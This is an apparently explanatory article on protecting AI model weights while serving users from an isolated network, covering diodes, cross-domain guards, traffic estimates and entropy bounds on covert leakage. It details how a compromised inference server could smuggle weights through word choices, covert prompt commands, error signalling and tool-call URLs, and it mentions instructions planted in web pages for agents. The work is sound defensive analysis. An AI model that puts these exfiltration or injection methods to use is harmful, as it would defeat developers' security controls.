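# Serving AI users from model weights kept in an isolated network

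## Why serving the public conflicts with isolating model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer can protect the weights by keeping them in a guarded building, on a network with no connection to the internet. But developers also sell access to their models, and the machines that produce replies for customers must hold the weights. A developer who wants both isolation and customers therefore has to leave two openings in the isolation, one for prompts to come in and one for replies to go out, and a thief can try to send the weights out along with the replies.

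Security engineers call that last step exfiltration, which means moving stolen data out of the place meant to hold it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an "unavoidable tension between accessibility and security" in any service of this kind.

### What a thief gains

Someone who can already use a model for a small fee may still want to steal it, partly because training one costs so much. RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief pays only to run the model, and avoids both the cost of training and the work of gathering data and tuning the training. The thief still needs computers and some knowledge of the model's architecture (how its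 parts fit together), but RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

Theft also takes away the developer's control over how the model is used. A customer's prompts pass through the developer's monitoring, and the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, explains in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) that a thief can avoid both safeguards. The thief runs the copy on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can remove the refusals with a little further training.

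### What the highest security level asks for

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, according to the attackers they can likely stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professional hackers, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, which could plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could build an SL5 system yet.

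At SL5, RAND wants every copy of the weights in one of two settings. The first is a completely isolated network. Several people must approve anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave each month by cable, disk and paper. That allowance suits a research laboratory but not obviously a chatbot with many users. Rinberg and colleagues say that traffic in and out of inference providers' data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Even 100 gigabytes a day, counting both directions, is about 3,000 a month.

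RAND did not expect a public service to follow that rule. It exempted models in production and assigned them to the second setting, a specialised device modelled on the hardware security module. A hardware security module is a sealed, tamper-resistant box that holds a cryptographic key and computes with it but never releases it. The equivalent for AI would hold the weights, answer prompts, and have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind and listed many unsolved questions about building one, such as how to copy weights from one box to another when demand rises.

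So the report that set the standard for isolation made public service depend on hardware that did not exist. Later work has mostly avoided the problem too. In a May 2025 talk published as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, listed among the open questions whether inference (running a trained model to answer prompts) could continue at all at SL5 (Thiergart, 2025). The group's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), followed ten months later. It allows inference for the developer's own staff and research, but prohibits external connections and states that the network has no publicly accessible components. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built only to serve a model, but they are meant for national security and emergency response, and the report states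 that their operating constraints limit wider use.

Thiergart and colleagues expect the economic value of the best models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, more than from customers. If they are right, a developer could avoid the conflict by isolating its strongest model and using it only in-house. The conflict remains for any model that is dangerous enough to isolate but that the developer still wants to sell.

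### How a model writes a reply

What a thief can hide in a reply depends on how the model produces the reply. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; three English words make about four tokens. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, working out each token from the prompt and the tokens already written. According to Rinberg and colleagues, prefill is typically three to ten times faster than decode, because during decode the chips spend much of their time reloading stored intermediate results from memory.

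At each step of decode the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software around the model then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it over more tokens.

Next the software draws one token at random from these probabilities. The randomness comes from a seed, a number that a fixed function uses to compute a new random-looking value for each position in the reply. For example, if the reply so far is "The sky was", the candidates might be "clear" with probability 0.5, "grey" with 0.3 and "dark" with 0.2. One common method lays the candidates end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "clear" covers 0 to 0.5, "grey" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "dark" covers 0.8 to 1. If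 the value computed for this position is 0.62, the next token is "grey". Another common method, the Gumbel-Max trick, uses the seed to compute a random offset g_i for every candidate and picks the token with the largest value of z_i / T + g_i. Over many draws, any given token is chosen as often by one method as by the other.

With either method, the prompt, weights, settings and seed together determine every token in principle, so anyone who has all four can reproduce the reply almost exactly. Small differences remain because chips round off as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on such things as how many other requests the server is handling. When two candidate tokens nearly tie, the difference can change which one is chosen. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed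 untampered replies from four openly available models with the seeds fixed, and between 0.4 and 1.75 percent of the tokens differed.

### The boundary and the path across it

An isolated domain is a network with no connection to outside networks except a few controlled crossings. Governments have long built such crossings for secret networks that must exchange some data with less secret ones. The Australian government's guidance, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), defines a "cross domain solution" as a system that an organisation can trust to enforce its rules on what flows between two security domains, even when an air gap otherwise separates them.

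The main devices for controlling data that crosses the boundary of an isolated network are data diodes and cross-domain guards. A data diode is hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A cross-domain guard inspects each message and passes only what its rules allow. The security firm Nexor explains in *Diodes are Diodes and Guards are Guards* that a diode's assurance rests on physics, while a guard's rests on inspection, often by software. A crossing can contain both, along with other checks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now describes the whole crossing as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

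For a public AI service, the simplest layout looks like this:

1. A user sends a prompt to the gateway, an internet-facing server that holds no weights.
2. The gateway hands the prompt to the inbound crossing, which lets it into the isolated domain.
3. The inference server, which holds the weights, runs the model and produces a reply.
4. The outbound crossing checks the reply and lets it out to the gateway.
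5. The gateway returns the reply to the user.

A real service would have a great many inference servers, and perhaps several crossings, but each request would still follow this path.

Diodes only partly solve this problem. A diode on the inbound crossing guarantees that nothing leaks back out the way the prompts came in. But the replies still need a way out, and a diode on the outbound crossing carries stolen weights as well as it carries replies. Nexor recommends a pair of opposed diodes for cases where the two streams are independent, such as a remote camera that sends video one way and receives steering commands the other way. In a chat service, the streams are linked because each reply answers a prompt. An accomplice outside can send instructions in as prompts and read the results in the replies, even when both diodes work correctly. Keeping stolen data in therefore depends on the guard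 and any limits the developer sets on the outbound crossing.

### The attacker

The attacker to plan for already has full control of the inference server and can read the weights, run any code and write every message that leaves the server. Accomplices outside have ordinary user accounts, so they can send any prompts they like and collect the replies. Rinberg and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions, but also let the accomplices choose the seeds, temperature and request rate.

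Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 adversary as about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Encryption does not protect the weights once such attackers control the chips, because the chips have to compute on unencrypted data. RAND's method also requires several independent layers of defence, eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the defenders believe it would hold after all the others had failed. Isolation that works only while the inference server is uncompromised would not meet this requirement.

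The attacker faces some limits. Nobody can carry a server or a disk out of the building. The crossings also still work as designed, since an attacker who controlled the outbound crossing as well would face no boundary at all. Rinberg and colleagues also rule out side channels, which leak information through something other than a message's content, such as the exact moment it leaves. That simplifies their mathematics, but a developer building a real crossing has to deal with timing too.

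In the "The sky was" example, the seed prescribes "grey", but a compromised server can ignore the seed. It can write "grey" to signal a 0 and "dark" to signal a 1, and an accomplice who knows the convention can read off one bit of the weights. The user sees a normal sentence either way, and the guard's rules about format or vocabulary would not block either word. Hiding data inside messages that look ordinary is called steganography, and it works wherever the model has more than one plausible way to continue. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, who work on detecting such leaks, accept that a developer can monitor the channel and limit its rate but cannot close it, because an inference server has to return tokens.

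Narrowing the outgoing channel may still be enough, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and each reply can hide only a little data. Rinberg and colleagues argue that if a leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. Nevo agrees when it comes to countries racing to have the best model, but worries more about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, which would still be possible after the developer had released a better one.

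A narrow channel also does little to protect small secrets. In experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for all 250 test replies. At 0.02 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 12,800 tokens, or a little under 10,000 words of ordinary-looking replies.

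## How prompts and replies cross the boundary, and at what speed and volume

Anything a thief sends out of the isolated domain over the network has to travel in the same messages as ordinary replies. The developer decides what those messages look like, how often they leave and what the guard checks in each one. Much of the equipment already exists because defence and intelligence agencies have long run similar crossings, but they use it mostly for documents, emails and short fixed-format messages. A chatbot sends far more messages, and its users expect a reply to start within a second or so.

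### One request, step by step

When a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, the user's app encrypts the question and sends it to the gateway. The gateway decrypts it so that a guard can read and check the text before it reaches the inference server. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) says a crossing should decrypt and inspect any encrypted data that passes through. Otherwise, a compromised server could fill its replies with stolen weights, since encrypted weights look just like encrypted text.

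The gateway then checks the user's account and discards anything the model doesn't need, such as cookies and browser details. It writes a plain record containing a request number (say 48213), the name of the model, the longest reply allowed (500 tokens), the temperature and the question. The user's name stays outside the isolated network, and the gateway keeps a list of which number belongs to which user.

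The record next reaches the inbound crossing. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells such equipment, describes a crossing made of two servers with a hardware device between them. The outer server ends the gateway's connection, copies the useful information into a simple data structure and passes that to the hardware. The hardware checks the structure in the circuits of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that an engineer can configure for one task, so the check uses no software that an attacker could exploit. It drops any structure that breaks the rules. The inner server receives only what passes, builds a new request from it and opens a new connection to the inference server.

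Engineers call this a protocol break. It protects the inference server from attacks on networking software, because none of the attacker's original packets get through. A diode also requires a protocol break. Most internet connections use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends whatever was lost. Confirmations can't travel backwards through a diode, so the crossing needs a protocol that works without them. ASD gives the example of UDP, which sends data without waiting for an answer. The developer then has to handle losses another way, perhaps by sending each record twice or by having the gateway resubmit any request that gets no reply.

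The inference server runs the model and writes a record containing the request number and the reply text. The outbound crossing takes this record apart, checks it and rebuilds it in the same way. It can also check that the reply matches a request, which is one of the principles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that Everfox lists. To do this, the outbound guard needs the inbound crossing to send it the number of each open request and the maximum length of its reply. The guard can then drop a reply with an unknown number, a second reply to the same request, or a reply that exceeds its limit.

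The gateway already keeps the list, so it could do the matching, but it faces the internet and an attacker may control it. Even an uncompromised gateway would reject a bad reply only after the data had left the isolated domain. Wherever the matching happens, it prevents a compromised server from sending messages at arbitrary times. It does not stop accomplices with user accounts from opening as many requests as they can pay for.

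Finally, the gateway looks up who sent request 48213 and returns the reply over that user's encrypted connection.

Some companies already sell equipment for nearly this arrangement. Becrypt (2026) describes an appliance that lets a program on a less trusted network send HTTP requests (the kind web browsers send) to a service on a more trusted one. It uses a separate one-way hardware path for each direction and a protocol break. Most AI companies let other programs use their models through an application programming interface (API) that works by HTTP requests, so carrying prompts and replies across the boundary is basically the same task.

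### Why two one-way links make a two-way channel

ASD recommends physically separate paths for inbound and outbound data, and engineers commonly build them with a pair of diodes. Each path can then have filters suited to its own traffic, and an attacker who breaks into the outer end of the outbound path can't send anything inwards through it.

Together, however, the two paths form a loop, because a thief can send instructions in prompts and receive the results in replies. The thief can even use the loop to correct errors. For example, malware on the inference server could cut the weights into numbered pieces. One prompt would secretly mean "send piece 17", and the next would ask for piece 18, or for piece 17 again if it arrived damaged. The thief would then have confirmations and repeats, as TCP provides, even though each wire runs strictly one way.

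The NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written for operators of industrial equipment, warns against relying on a design that has a diode in each direction and software on the trusted side that processes untrusted content and coordinates the two flows. The NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", a common design that engineers should avoid, and gives an API as an example of traffic that might tempt someone to build one. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content before it reaches software on the trusted side.

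That minimum makes it harder to break into the inference server with malformed data, but the loop remains as long as the service answers questions.

### What a guard can check

A guard allows data that matches a description, called a schema, and blocks everything else. For the reply about the sky, the schema might require exactly two fields, the number of a request that is still open, no more than 500 tokens of text, and only characters from a permitted set. ASD also wants the crossing to monitor the size and quantity of traffic and to act when either passes a threshold. The output limits discussed later are based on this guidance.

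The text field is the hardest to check because text can contain other kinds of data. Base64, for example, is a standard way to write any file as a string of letters and digits. NCSC advises operators to decode such strings and check what is inside, since checking only their length and format would miss it. An industrial controller that reports temperatures should send only predictable data, but chatbot users ask for computer code, long tables of numbers and sometimes base64 itself. A guard that blocked all of these would make the service much less useful, while one that allowed them would let a thief send data out almost openly.

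Rebuilding each message removes some of the places where data can be hidden. Everfox extracts the business information from a file and builds a new file around it, which leaves behind anything concealed in unused parts of the format. Plain text has few unused parts, but a compromised server could still hide data in it by varying the number of spaces between words, inserting invisible characters or replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. A guard can convert all these variations to one standard form without changing anything the user would notice.

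The words themselves still have to get through, because they are what the user paid for. That includes the choice between "grey" and "dark" in the earlier example, since the guard has no way to detect what the thief and an accomplice have agreed it means. Everfox states that the software that extracts and rebuilds content does not detect extra data that someone may be smuggling out. It says this is by design, because the software rebuilds everything and does not try to recognise attacks.

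ASD reaches a similar conclusion about crossings in general. It calls the methods for hiding data inside valid data effectively unlimited, and says that a crossing which handles complex data can only reduce the bandwidth available to a thief. Neither lists of forbidden words nor human reviewers solve the problem. ASD warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. A service that sends thousands of replies a second also couldn't have people review them all.

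A developer could put a language model inside the guard to check whether replies look natural. This might catch a clumsy thief who sends gibberish. But it would put a large, complicated piece of software at the boundary, where ASD wants designs to be as simple as possible, and it still couldn't determine whether "grey" was the word the real model would have produced. Checking that requires running the real model again.

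A guard is good at limiting a thief to ordinary-looking text but poor at detecting what is hidden in that text. A security engineer might still want one, because without it the server could send anything.

### Who sets the standards, and how long a guard takes to build

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for crossings that protect classified government information. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes a programme called Raise the Bar, which covers how these crossings are designed, tested and used. The detailed standards are kept on restricted government networks, so a private AI company that wanted to meet them would probably need the government's help or have to buy from a supplier that already has access.

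*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) gives the US Defense Department's view of guards. A guard connects networks at different levels of trust, whereas a firewall usually connects networks at the same level. It allows only a few services through and has to pass government-run tests. Adam advises agencies to buy or adapt an existing product and to build a new one only as a last resort. Building one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but it might replace its model several times before the guard was ready.

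The chatbot's developer writes the software on both sides of the crossing and can choose a very simple record format, whereas an army has to accept whatever formats its older systems and its allies use. Adapting an existing guard looks feasible if the developer sticks to plain text. Each new feature, such as voice or file uploads, would require new rules and tests.

British guidance has also moved closer to this kind of use. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate risk, and asks organisations to design the data flow from end to end. According to Digital Watch, it covers interactions with services through APIs and largely replaces the older principles for new designs. Everfox's brochure follows the older principles.

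### How much text crosses the boundary

A token of English takes about four bytes as plain text. A service that sends a terabyte (TB) of text a day averages about 93 million bits per second (93 Mbit/s), which is slower than many home internet connections.

In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces one terabyte of output a day. They start with OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models and reported about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or roughly 1 trillion a day. They allow two bytes per token, count half the tokens as output, and guess that OpenAI produces about four times as much as OpenRouter carries.

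These inputs give 4 TB. The published calculation counts 1 trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 gigabytes (GB), but they come to 2 TB. Rinberg and colleagues also suspect that fewer than half the tokens are output, and a commenter on their post suggests about 10 percent, based on OpenRouter's numbers. At 10 percent, the corrected total is 0.8 TB, which is close to the original estimate, more or less by luck.

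Companies have published several other counts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. The commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues adds two from 2025: about 1,000 trillion tokens a month for Google in July, and 8.64 trillion a day for OpenAI's API in October, not counting ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. The newest figure is for a single model, Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on November 18 and which passed 100 trillion API tokens by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

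The table converts these counts into outgoing text at four bytes per token, assuming that 10 percent of the tokens are output. The first row counts all the tokens because Altman's figure was for output only.

| Date | What the company counted | Outgoing text per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | OpenAI: 100 billion words a day | 0.5 TB | 49 Mbit/s |
| July 2025 | Google: 1,000 trillion tokens a month | 13 TB | 1,200 Mbit/s |
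| October 2025 | OpenAI's API: 8.64 trillion tokens a day | 3.5 TB | 320 Mbit/s |
| October 2026 | Google's APIs: 32 billion tokens a minute | 18 TB | 1,700 Mbit/s |
| November–December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon's API: 100 trillion tokens in 16 days | 2.5 TB | 230 Mbit/s |

The 10 percent share is the weakest part of these estimates. If the true share were 5 percent, every row but the first would halve. The counts may also include text that never needs to leave the isolated domain, such as the long reasoning that many models write before they answer.

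The last row is probably the most useful for sizing a crossing, because a developer might isolate only its strongest model. Even that traffic could be split among several crossings. The commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues divides Google's 2025 output among a guessed ten data centres, each of which would have its own crossing.

Growth is hard to predict. The same commenter noticed that Google's count had doubled in two months and extrapolated to a sixteenfold increase in eight. Rijo reports that Google's APIs grew 40 percent in three months in 2026, a rate that would multiply traffic by about 2.5 in eight months. The two figures cover different sets of products, but the slower rate is more recent.

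All of these rates are averages over a day or longer, but a crossing needs enough capacity for peak traffic. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, a service that sends 1 TB a day needs about 280 Mbit/s. The factor of three is an assumption, because AI companies rarely publish their hourly patterns. Traffic would vary less over the day for a global service than for one whose users all live in a few time zones.

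Images, audio and video carry much more data than text. A 500-token reply takes about 2,000 bytes, so a one-megabyte image is as large as 500 such replies. Text arriving at 50 tokens a second uses 1,600 bits per second. Compressed speech might use 24,000, and a video stream 5 million, as much as 3,000 people reading text. Pictures and sound also have far more room for hidden data, because people can't see or hear small changes to a pixel or a sound wave. A developer that wants a narrow, checkable crossing therefore has good reason to serve only text from the isolated domain. A less sensitive model outside could turn that text into speech or pictures.

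### Bits, messages or depth of inspection

Data centres commonly use network links that carry 10 billion bits per second, so bandwidth is unlikely to stop a text service. The number of messages is a bigger problem. At four bytes per token, 1 TB a day is 250 billion tokens, or about 2.9 million a second. If each reply is 500 tokens long and is written at 50 tokens a second, the service finishes about 5,800 replies a second and has about 58,000 in progress at any moment.

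Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each piece as soon as the model has generated it. If each token were sent in its own message, the guard would have to handle 2.9 million messages a second. The smallest Ethernet frame takes up 84 bytes of a link's capacity, including the gap that follows it, so 93 Mbit/s of text would become about 1,900 Mbit/s of traffic, most of it overhead.

How many guards this takes depends on how long each check lasts. The number of checks under way at once is the number of messages per second multiplied by the duration of a check. For checks of 20 milliseconds (ms), the numbers are:

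| Each message holds | Messages per second | Checks under way at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2,900,000 | 58,000 |
| 10 tokens | 290,000 | 5,800 |
| A whole reply of 500 tokens | 5,800 | 116 |

The table makes longer messages look somewhat better than they are, because a check that examines every word takes longer on them. Sending fewer, larger messages saves some of the fixed time spent opening, matching and rebuilding each one, but not the time spent reading the text.

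The likely limit is therefore how thoroughly each message is inspected. A hardware check of lengths, characters and request numbers might take microseconds, so a modest number of devices could handle the whole load. A check that runs a language model over every reply might need a room full of computers. The developer can add guards in parallel, but each one is another machine to protect, and any limit on total output has to count what leaves through all of them.

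Stricter standards tend to make checks slower. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* warns customers that the NSA's rules have led to more complex designs, which affect both cost and performance. Owl sells this equipment and has an interest in explaining its prices, but it is plausible that the added complexity makes the equipment slower and more expensive.

### How long a check delays the reply

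At 50 tokens a second, the model takes ten seconds to write a 500-token reply. With streaming, the user can start reading almost at once. If the guard spends 20 ms checking each token as it arrives, the delays don't add up, because the guard checks one token while the model writes the next. Every token reaches the user 20 ms late, and the last one arrives after 10.02 seconds.

This works only if the guard keeps pace. At 50 tokens a second, a new token arrives every 20 ms, so a guard that checks one token at a time can just keep up if each check takes about 20 ms. If each check took 30 ms, the guard would fall 10 ms further behind with every token and finish a 500-token reply about five seconds late. A faster model causes the same problem, because at 200 tokens a second the gap between tokens is only 5 ms. In both cases, the guard has to check several tokens at once, in parallel or as a group.

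Some checks can't start until the reply is complete. A guard might decode a long string that someone could have spread over many messages, or compare the length of the whole reply with a limit before releasing any of it. The user then sees an empty screen for ten seconds and gets all the text at once. The full reply is delayed only by the time the check takes, but most people would find the service much slower.

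For software using the model, the same delay may hardly matter. A program that requests a list of prices usually can't do anything until it has the whole list. It would have waited ten seconds anyway, so checking the whole reply adds only the 20 ms. A developer could use the slower, more thorough check for such programs and stream only to people reading along.

### Putting several tokens or users in one message

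Between these extremes, the server can send tokens in groups. At 50 tokens a second, a group of ten delays its first token by a little under 0.2 seconds, and the text appears in bursts of seven or eight words. A group of 25 tokens, about a sentence, delays its first token by roughly half a second. Either delay seems tolerable in a chat, and the number of messages falls by a factor of 10 or 25.

The server can also put pieces of many users' replies into one message. A message might hold ten tokens for each of 128 users, or about 5,000 bytes of text plus a request number for each user. The service described above would then send about 2,300 messages a second, instead of the 2.9 million it would need if it sent each token separately. Sending these messages at regular intervals also makes it harder for a thief to signal through timing.

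Putting 128 users' text in one message has drawbacks, though. The guard has to split the message to match each piece to its request, and a mistake could show one user's reply to another. If one piece breaks the rules and the guard drops the whole message, the other 127 users lose text. Grouping also weakens a protection that some guards offer. Everfox's guard can start a separate process for each item of data, so that an attack hidden in one item can't affect the next, and ASD wants parts that process complex data to reset between sessions. When one item holds text from 128 users, those users aren't separated from each other unless the guard splits the message first.

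Measurements would be more convincing than this arithmetic. Everfox advertises delivery in "near-real time", which could mean 20 ms or several seconds. Owl Cyber Defense's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Data* promotes guards for military AI systems but gives no speed or delay figures and describes no test. ASD's guidance doesn't report a test of a guard with a language model behind it either. Such tests may exist, especially inside governments, but until someone publishes one, a developer can't be sure that an existing guard could carry a public chatbot's traffic.

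### What can come in with the prompts

The outbound crossing gets most of the attention because the weights would leave through it. The inbound crossing matters too, because an attacker may try to take over an inference server with a prompt. In this kind of attack, which ASD lists among the basic threats to any crossing, an outsider gets malicious software into the protected network, and the software then leaks data through the return path.

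Uploaded files are the easiest route for an attacker to try. When a user uploads a PDF, spreadsheet or photograph, a program called a parser converts it into a form the model can read. These formats are complicated and parsers often contain bugs, so a deliberately malformed file can sometimes make the parser run the attacker's code. Files can also contain other files, each of which needs its own parser.

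The safest place for the parser is outside the isolated domain. A server there can convert a PDF into plain text and a photograph into a simple grid of pixels, so that only the result needs to cross. If a malicious file takes over that server, the attacker controls a machine that holds no weights but can still send whatever it is allowed to send, so the hardware check comes next. Hardware can easily verify a grid of fixed size, but the grid is large, at about 3 megabytes for an uncompressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Large inbound transfers are less worrying than large outbound ones because they can't carry the weights away.

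Converting a file to plain text loses charts, formulas and layout, which some questions depend on. Everfox removes any embedded content that its software can't extract and rebuild, so a user who asks about an unusual file may get an answer based on only part of it.

Plain text is much safer than a PDF, but it isn't harmless. If malware is already on the inference server, an ordinary prompt can give it orders. A request for a soup recipe with leeks, barley and thyme could mean "start sending piece 17". The guard can't recognise the order for the same reason it can't recognise a secret in a reply. For files, ASD suggests converting the data into a different form with the same meaning, which destroys anything hidden in the original bytes. A developer could try the same with prompts by having another model rephrase them. But any faithful rewording would keep the leeks and barley, so the order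 would still get through, and users who ask about exact wording or code would get worse answers.

Commands to malware can be very short, so limiting prompt size wouldn't keep them out. The developer gains more by making the initial break-in difficult and by assuming that any attacker who succeeds will be able to communicate with the malware.

A compromised server could use the guard's refusals to send data to an accomplice. It could deliberately break the guard's rules so that the accomplice gets an error instead of a reply, with an error meaning 1 and a reply meaning 0. ASD wants failed operations to reveal nothing about security to the outside. A uniform error message helps only a little here, because the accomplice can always tell that no answer came. However, the developer can count errors, and a server that produces many of them is worth inspecting.

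### Agents and their tool calls

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies the details. Other software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as new input, and the model then decides on the next step.

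If the tools run outside the isolated domain, each step requires two crossings, one out for the call and one in for the result. The added delay is small compared with the time the work takes. At 20 ms per crossing, a 100-step task takes four seconds longer. The volume of incoming data grows much more. Rinberg and colleagues collected rough figures from about 20 people who work on AI safety, and estimated that their agents and other API use produced 5 GB of outgoing data a week and about 20 times as much incoming data.

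Many APIs require the whole conversation to be resent at every step, which increases the traffic into the isolated network. Suppose a model makes 100 tool calls of 100 tokens each, and each call returns 2,000 tokens. The model writes 10,000 tokens of calls and receives 200,000 tokens of results, but if the software outside resends the full history every time, more than 10 million tokens enter the network. A developer can avoid this by storing the conversation inside the network and sending in only what is new. The servers inside then hold more of the users' data for longer, so an attacker who reaches them can read more of it.

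Tool results are also the least trustworthy input the model receives, because they can include web pages written by anyone, while prompts come from people with accounts. A page's author may have planted instructions for the model or commands for malware on the server. The accomplice can then send these without an account with the AI company, by putting them on a page that some customer's agent is likely to visit.

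Outgoing tool calls create a similar problem in the other direction. They are easier to check than chat replies because a guard can confirm that each call names a permitted tool and has the right fields. But the fields often contain free text. Malware on the inference server can make an agent request a page from the thief's website and put stolen data in the page's address. The software outside will then send the data directly to the thief, and the customer may never look at the address.

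Running the tools inside the isolated domain avoids the crossings but brings other people's code closer to the weights. It also doesn't work for tools that need the internet. The developer could limit agents to approved websites or require the customer to confirm each new address. But the limit would make agents less useful, and a customer who has to confirm hundreds of addresses will probably stop reading them.

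## How much hidden data a model's replies can carry

Even if a guard forces a compromised server to send ordinary-looking text, the server can still hide data in its choice of words, such as "grey" or "dark" after "The sky was". Each choice carries very little, but a large service makes an enormous number of them, so it takes a calculation to tell whether the weights would leak in days or decades.

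### Measuring choice in bits

Picking one of two equally likely words carries one bit of data. Picking one of four carries two bits, and picking one of n carries log2(n). When some words are likelier than others, the pick carries less on average. Entropy is the measure that takes this into account:

H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

Here p_i is the probability of token i. With the probabilities from the earlier example (0.5 for "clear", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.2 for "dark"), the entropy is 1.49 bits. If "clear" had a probability of 0.99 and one other word had the remaining 0.01, the entropy would be only 0.08 bits.

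Many of the tokens in a typical reply have an entropy closer to 0.08 than to 1.49. "The United States of" has one obvious continuation, and so does the first half of a word that the model writes in two tokens. The entropy of a whole reply is the sum of each token's entropy given the tokens before it, averaged over all the replies the model might give.

A thief can hide no more data in a model's replies than the replies' total entropy. Rinberg and colleagues prove this in their paper on verifying inference, using a theorem Claude Shannon published in 1948. Suppose a model's replies to some prompt have an entropy of 150 bits. Shannon showed that a good code can represent such replies in about 150 bits on average. If a thief could hide 200 random bits in each reply, then anyone could compress 200 random bits to about 150 by hiding them in a reply and encoding it. No method can compress random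 bits, so the thief can't hide that many. Well-compressed weights look much like random bits, so the limit applies to them too.

The entropy in this limit is the entropy of the replies the compromised server actually sends. The server could raise it by choosing unlikely words more often than the real model does, but a defender with enough replies might notice the statistical difference from normal ones. A thief who wants to avoid leaving that trace can use only the model's own entropy.

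### From 17 bits per token to about one

A server that could send any token could hide far more data in its replies. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token could carry log2(130,000), or about 17 bits, so a 500-token reply could carry about a kilobyte. But the reply would be gibberish, and a language model in the guard could flag it as too improbable. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a careful thief can get past such a filter by changing words only where the alternatives are also likely, but the reply then carries much less data.

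One way to estimate the remaining room for hidden data is to compress real replies, because no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to compress conversations between chatbots and real users. The compressed text took up 18 percent of the space the tokens would need if every token were equally likely. Adapting the small model to particular topics reduced this to 9 percent. At 17 bits per token before compression, that is about 3 bits and 1.5 bits per token.

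Both figures probably overestimate how much data a thief could hide. The small model predicts a reply less accurately than the model that wrote it, so it uses too many bits for words to which the original model gave a probability near 1.

Another estimate uses the token probabilities of the model writing the reply. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor", the number of equally likely tokens that would give the model as much choice as it has at each step. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy per token. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, had a branching factor of 1.28, or 0.36 bits per token, when answering science and mathematics exam questions. A similar model trained to reason at length had a branching factor of 1.23, or 0.30 bits per token.

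Stories leave a model more freedom in choosing each word. In one set of models that Yang and colleagues tested, the branching factor for story writing was about 4 (2 bits per token) before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and about 2.2 (1.1 bits per token) afterwards. They also found that the branching factor usually drops as a reply gets longer, because each word already written narrows down what can follow.

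These measurements left out the least likely tokens, which lowers the figures somewhat, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for the leading closed models. Still, a reasonable guess is that a thief could undetectably hide between 0.3 and 1.5 bits per token, or between 19 and 94 bytes in a 500-token reply.

The accomplices choose the prompts, so they would ask for stories more often than for exam answers. They could also ask for strings of random digits, which have an entropy of 3.3 bits per digit. Honest users sometimes want such strings too, as test data or as part of a password. A developer could have a program outside the isolated domain produce them, since that doesn't require the model. A high temperature also raises the entropy, so it would help not to let users set the temperature. Rinberg and colleagues call it an open question how much a motivated attacker could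 gain from well-chosen prompts and settings.

### Why reading the text more closely doesn't help

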